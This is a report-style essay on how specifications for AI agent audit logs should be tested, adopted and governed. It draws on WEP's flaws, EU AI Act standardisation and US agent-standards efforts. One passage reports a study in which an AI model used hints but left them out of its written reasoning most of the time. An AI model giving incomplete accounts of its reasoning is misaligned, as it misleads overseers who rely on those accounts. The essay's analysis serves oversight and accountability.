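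A confident wrong answer should count as worse than "the logs don't show this". Evidence that points to the wrong company may cost an innocent party money, whereas the traveller is no worse off if the log contains nothing about the fee.

The errors would help specification writers. If investigators fail on the same incident with every product's logs, the specification probably lacks a requirement. If they fail with only one product's logs, its developers probably made a mistake. The test therefore works best with several independent implementations.

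It would also take fairly little time. If two investigators each spend three hours on each of 30 incidents, they need 180 hours, or a little over a month of one person's work. Thirty incidents give only a rough score, though. If an investigator gets 27 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. Adding investigators would show whether they agree with one another, but narrowing that interval would take more incidents.

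The test has weaknesses that more money wouldn't remove. The team can stage only the failures it thinks of, and companies may tune their logs to familiar incidents, so the team would have to keep some test incidents secret and replace them regularly. Companies may also log more carefully during a trial than afterwards. A good result shows that an honest company can produce a useful log with the format, but doesn't show that companies will do so.

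#### Do investigators succeed with real logs?

Audit logs can do very badly when checked against known actions. In 2012, Jason King, Ben Smith and Laurie Williams tested the audit logs of three open-source health record systems. They based 58 tests on a certification body's criteria and looked for evidence of specific user actions in each system's log. Only about 4% of the tests passed. Users could change a patient's details, or another user's access rights, without leaving a trace of who had done it. The researchers partly blamed general logging guidelines for being too vague about which events to record, and agent logs could easily have the same problem.

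Studies of AI agents come closer to the reconstruction test. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and asked language models to identify the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time. The same year, Darshan Deshpande and colleagues at the company Patronus AI marked 841 errors in 148 agent traces. The best model they tested located and correctly classified only 11% of them.

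Those models are old by late 2026, and current ones would probably do much better. Human readers can also agree quite well when the categories are clear. Mert Cemri and colleagues defined 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems, and their annotators reached a kappa score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But all three agent studies covered what went wrong, not who had authorized it, and the readers had fuller records than a privacy-conscious company would hand over. The results show that a detailed trace can be hard to interpret, but they don't show how any proposed audit format would score.

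Recording the agent's reasoning may help less than it seems. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints to answer questions but mentioned them in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. An investigator should check an agent's explanation against other records.

### Privacy and cost

A log that is useful to an investigator may also be useful to a spy. For example, the traveller's instructions could reveal an illness or a job interview. Kühlewind and Birkholz want formats to let companies register only a hash of a conversation and keep the text elsewhere. An investigator can later use the hash to confirm that the text is the original, as long as someone has kept the text.

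A plain hash can fail to hide short or predictable data. If a log entry contains the hash of a six-digit booking number, anyone can hash all one million possible numbers and find the match. The usual remedy is to add a long secret random number to the data before hashing and reveal that number only to the investigator. Sharif's draft describes its input field as a simple hash of the input, which would be unsafe for such messages.

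Even without readable text, the records show that an interaction took place and when. If companies use the same identifier for a trip, they can also link the traveller's activities. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the shared one so that only the auditor can read it. Both options protect the traveller but make the investigator depend on whoever can match the records.

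These measures don't fully resolve the objection, because either someone keeps the sensitive text or no one can read it later. But the reconstruction test could show how much text is necessary if investigators worked on comparable incidents, some with full logs and some with redacted ones. If they do about equally well with both, there is no good reason for the specification to require full conversations.

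The other objection is the cost of storage. Suppose a company handles a million trips a day, each trip produces 200 records of 2 kilobytes, and the company keeps the records for six months. It would store about 73 terabytes, at a cost of around $1,500 a month if storage is 2 cents per gigabyte. If it also kept everything the model read, at perhaps 50 megabytes a trip, the bill would be about $180,000 a month. Storage cost is therefore a weak reason to reject short, structured records, though it is a much better reason not to keep everything.

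Paying an independent recorder and changing old booking software would probably cost more than the storage. A receipt from the seller may be enough for a 30-euro train ticket. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise reserve outside registration for "consequential records", but a specification would have to define that term before two companies could apply it consistently.

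## What happens when a law or a market adopts a specification too early?

Formal analysis, field trials and reconstruction tests take time, and buyers and lawmakers often want a specification before the results are in. The first encryption system for Wi-Fi is a good example of the harm early adoption can cause.

### Nine years of WEP

In 1997 IEEE, the engineers' association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, approved Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). It was supposed to make a wireless connection as private as a cable. WEP scrambled each packet with a sequence made from a shared secret key and a 24-bit number, which the sender transmitted openly. As in the KRACK attack, two packets scrambled with the same sequence can reveal each other's contents, so the number must never repeat. But 24 bits allow only about 16.8 million values. An access point sending 1,500-byte packets at 11 megabits a second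 would run out in

2^24 × 1,500 × 8 / 11,000,000 ≈ 18,300 seconds, or about five hours.

If devices picked the numbers at random, the first repeat would probably come within about 5,000 packets, or a few seconds. WEP also relied on a checksum designed to catch accidental errors, so an attacker could flip bits in an encrypted packet and correct the checksum to match without knowing the key.

Jesse Walker of Intel warned IEEE about WEP's design in October 2000, and Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner published practical attacks in early 2001. That August, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed how to recover the key itself, and free software soon did this automatically. Borisov and his colleagues thought a public review by cryptographers would have prevented the problems they found. Interoperability tests couldn't have prevented them, because products that correctly followed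 WEP worked together.

Replacing WEP took much longer than breaking it. Many Wi-Fi cards couldn't run stronger encryption, so in 2003 the Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade group, introduced a stopgap called WPA that worked on most of the old hardware. IEEE approved the full replacement in 2004. In 2005 and 2006, intruders stole the details of at least 45 million payment cards from the retailer TJX, which was still using WEP in some shops. The payment card industry allowed existing shop networks to use WEP until the end of June 2010, nine years after researchers broke it.

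### When is it worth waiting?

A flaw in a specification adopted too early does harm until everyone has replaced the affected products, and replacing them costs money. Waiting also has risks. If IEEE had left encryption out of the 1997 standard, early Wi-Fi might have had no encryption, or each manufacturer might have used its own proprietary scheme. Products can also settle on a design without formal review, as they did with robots.txt for 28 years, and regulators may have no specification to cite when a law takes effect.

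Suppose D more years of review would find any serious flaw. Let W be the yearly harm from having no standard, f the chance that there is a serious flaw, R the cost of replacing the products, L the yearly harm from the flaw, and T the number of years that replacement takes. Approving now is cheaper if

D·W > f(R + T·L).

Suppose delaying a specification by one year costs 20 million euros, and there is a 30% chance that it has a flaw. If it does, replacing the products costs 30 million, and the flaw causes losses of 10 million a year until they are replaced. If replacement takes two years, approving early has an expected cost of 0.3 × (30 + 20) = 15 million euros, which is less than the cost of waiting. If it takes six years, the expected cost rises to 0.3 × (30 + 60) = 27 million, and waiting is better.

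Nobody knows these figures in advance, but adopters of a specification have some control over T. For instance, they can require products that accept updates and name the person who can order a replacement. A law often lengthens T because it gives companies a legal reason to keep following the version it recognises.

### How EU law raises the stakes

EU product laws often state a requirement in general terms and leave the details to standards. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

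Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events. Suppose a harmonised standard for this logging did not require an entry when a manager overrides an agent that screens job applicants. Every supplier could follow the standard and be presumed to comply with Article 12, while a rejected applicant would have no record of who made the decision. A supplier that added the missing entry would pay more and gain no further legal protection.

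The EU has so far had the opposite problem, because most of the standards don't exist yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the two organisations writing them, CEN and CENELEC, have missed two deadlines.

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
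| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| Mid-2026 | The EU postpones the rules for high-risk AI, partly because of the missing standards |
| October 2026 | The first standard appears, on quality management for AI providers |
| December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment, 16 months later than planned |
| August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, a year later than planned |

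The October publication was a step forward, but a standard creates the presumption of conformity only once the Commission has also cited it. European Parliament Research adds that, by October, the Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose AI models. Developers of those models are directed to a code of practice instead, but following it doesn't give them the presumption.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes to the Act are mostly cosmetic and that the postponement only gives Brussels more time. More time is still useful if people spend it testing the drafts. It would have been unfair to make companies comply in August 2026 with requirements whose technical details were still missing.

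CEN and CENELEC have also tried to work faster. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) mentions two decisions by the CEN and CENELEC technical board to support the AI committee. The measures that autumn let a small group finish the most delayed drafts, and let CEN and CENELEC publish a standard after a successful first ballot without the usual final vote. Skipping that vote saves months, but it also removes countries' last chance to reject a text that has changed in response to comments.

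#### What the Commission checks

In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how it reviews the standards. Officials use a checklist to assess whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and whether its tests are reproducible and show compliance objectively. These are good criteria, but officials apply them mainly by reading the text, and the checks the Commission describes don't include having two teams build something from it. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together.

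The Commission also considered whether it could use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, and decided that it couldn't. The standard and the AI Act define "risk" differently and set different objectives for the management system. A mature standard can therefore be unsuitable for a particular law. An agent standard that manages risk to the company running the agent may do little to protect the traveller.

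If a cited standard proves inadequate, an EU country or the European Parliament can formally object. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. This is an important safeguard, but no event, such as a published attack, triggers it automatically. The Commission could also write its own "common specifications" if the standards organisations deliver inadequate standards, though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

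### What a ballot secures

ISO and IEC approve international standards by consensus and a ballot of national bodies. ISO defines consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on important points from any major interest. At the main voting stage, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, ignoring abstentions. CEN and CENELEC also use national votes, weighted by population.

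Suppose 30 participating members receive a draft permission standard. Twenty vote for it, five vote against and five abstain, so it passes with 80% of the votes cast. All 20 supporters may have read it carefully without anyone having implemented it, because neither system generally requires working software.

Vague wording can make a specification easier to agree on, because delegations can interpret it differently. One delegation may vote for "the total price of bookings" because it thinks refunds restore the allowance, and another because it thinks they don't. Their companies then build different products. According to an article in *The European Files* written from the standards organisations' side, bringing everyone together ensures a "unified interpretation of legal requirements". Discussion can remove misunderstandings, and a ballot gives many countries a chance to raise objections,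 but neither ensures that everyone interprets the text the same way.

Office Open XML, the document format behind Microsoft Office, failed its first ISO/IEC ballot in 2007. It passed in 2008, after changes to the text, with the support of 24 of the 32 participating members that voted. Microsoft, the format's sponsor, hadn't yet implemented the approved text. Alex Brown, who had chaired the meeting on the changes, then tested an Office 2007 document against the stricter of the standard's two variants and got about 122,000 error messages. Microsoft Office couldn't save files in that variant until the 2013 version.

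A company can also follow every step a management standard sets for preventing bias and still sell a biased system. Euronews (2025) quotes Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European AI committee, as saying that standards organisations tend to focus on processes, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. For agents, a standard might require a company to have a procedure for setting spending limits but not require anyone to check that the booking tool enforces them.

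### The United States: consultations and company rules

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the initiative's three areas of work as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. NIST promises voluntary guidelines and security evaluations that protocol designers and consumers can use on its page *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

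Its early outputs were mainly consultations, including a request for information on agent security, with responses due in March, and the concept paper on agent identity, with responses due in April. CAISI also planned meetings, starting in April, about what prevents particular industries from adopting agents. The identity project was still at the comment stage in November. This slow start is frustrating for a company that needs a specification now, but it also means NIST hasn't endorsed an untested one.

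The evaluations could be the most valuable part, but they will help standards groups only if NIST publishes them. Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI* reports that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. That instruction concerned a separate government framework, but a similar restriction on agent tests would keep the evidence from outside reviewers.

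The White House's AI accord has much shorter deadlines. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. On 3 December they agreed to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are supposed to include preventing models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, which is directly relevant to agents.

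"Standard" here means a company's internal rule, which no recognised body has to approve. Six companies could write six different rules and all meet the deadline. Each must hire an outside auditor by 31 December, so an auditor who starts that day will have a month before the rules are due. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

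Internal rules written quickly are better than none, and a company can correct its own rule in a week. The greater risk is that a regulator or customer later copies one of these rules because it already exists. Publishing the rules and the auditors' findings would at least let outsiders judge whether the rules are worth copying.

### Ways to act before the evidence is complete

A standards body or regulator can limit what it approves, for how long, or for whom, instead of giving full approval or doing nothing.

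An experimental label lets people build and test a design without presenting it as finished. The IETF used one for Certificate Transparency, and ISO and IEC can publish a Technical Specification when a subject is still developing. But buyers may never see the label, and an agent protocol can spread as quickly as MCP did and become the common choice before the experiment ends.

A contract can cite a dated version as a fixed text, but that text goes out of date. At the pace of MCP's first two years, an 18-month public purchase could end up three versions behind. The buyer could name a dated version as the minimum and accept later ones that pass the same conformance tests, as long as somebody maintains those tests.

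An expiry date prevents a provisional text from becoming permanent by neglect. An ISO or IEC Publicly Available Specification lasts for up to three years and can be extended once, for up to three more. Its committee then has to turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it. Even the first three years are longer than MCP has existed. A six-month limit would suit the technology better, but it would give companies little time to build anything, and a busy committee might renew the text without reviewing it. The IETF's annual reviews stopped happening, so withdrawal should be automatic unless somebody presents specific new evidence. Readers will still need an expired log format for as long as disputes about old records can arise.

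Pilot use limits the number of people a mistake can harm. The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for developing and testing AI systems, by August 2027. But pilots tend to attract careful volunteers, and the product may change before the results are in. If a 12-month trial records 3,000 clean sessions but the company replaces the AI model every three months, each model has only about 750 sessions, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 3/750, or 0.4%. Results about fixed rules, such as whether a refund restores the allowance, stay valid longer because they don't depend on the model.

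A standards body can also approve the stable parts separately. WPA did roughly this for Wi-Fi by using finished pieces of IEEE's replacement while work continued on the rest. A standards body could approve a format for signed agent permissions now and leave shared budgets for later. The danger is that gaps remain between the parts. For example, helper agents with valid permissions could still overspend together, so the standards body has to state clearly that its approval doesn't cover a combined limit.

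Planned retirement means setting an end date and preparing a successor while the first version still works. NIST announced in 2022 that it would retire SHA-1, an old hash function, by the end of 2030, although researchers had been publishing serious attacks since 2005. A date that seems cautious can also prove too late, as the December discoveries about internet cryptography showed. Agent software is easier to update than the Wi-Fi cards of the 1990s, which should shorten T. But old agents may keep running after their maker loses interest, so booking tools need a set date to start refusing the old version.

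Separate approval seems the most useful of these measures for agents, because message formats and signatures change more slowly than model behaviour. Experimental labels are the weakest on their own, because they work only if buyers heed them.

### Who takes part and who pays?

Most of these measures require somebody to judge when the evidence is good enough, so it matters who makes that judgment. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the national bodies working on AI standards. Euronews reported its finding that 56% of the experts in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands represented corporate interests.

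The European Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire with a different result, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts on the European committee. Both findings could be true, because they cover different groups. The "independents" category is also unclear, since a consultant may be independent on paper but have technology companies as clients. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose those clients.

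Outsiders can't easily check who employs the committee's experts. According to the European Commission, the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not the expert's employer. A code of conduct discourages participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission also argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that drafts aren't yet part of EU law.

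The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, notes that the EU's highest court has required access to finished harmonised standards but hasn't decided whether the public should also see minutes and lists of participants. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the Ombudsman had asked the Commission for more openness. She has a good case, because by the time a finished standard is public, the committee has already chosen between alternatives that outsiders never saw.

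Attendance also costs money. If each of the European committee's five working groups takes an expert eight hours a week, for 45 weeks a year at 80 euros an hour, covering all five would cost 144,000 euros a year. The EU gives the trade union confederation an average of 366,000 euros a year for its work on all standards, not just AI. Consumer groups get 1.37 million, environmental groups 833,000 and small businesses 1.65 million. This funding has produced influence, as the small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management and the trade unions lead the one on inclusiveness. But a large technology company can pay for several full-time experts without a grant.

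Money can also affect the vote itself. Shortly before Sweden's 2007 vote on Office Open XML, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, paid to join the national committee, which then voted yes. The Swedish standards institute later annulled the result because one company had voted twice, not because the newcomers had joined. A vote count is therefore of little use unless readers also know who voted.

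The Commission is right that industry has to be closely involved, because its engineers know what they can build and will have to build it. A committee drawn mostly from industry can write a clear message format, and outsiders can test the format themselves. Such a committee deserves less trust when it decides who bears a loss. If hotels, agent companies and payment firms write the rule for a mistaken cancellation, they may quickly agree that the traveller should pay, and no interoperability test will show that nobody represented the traveller.
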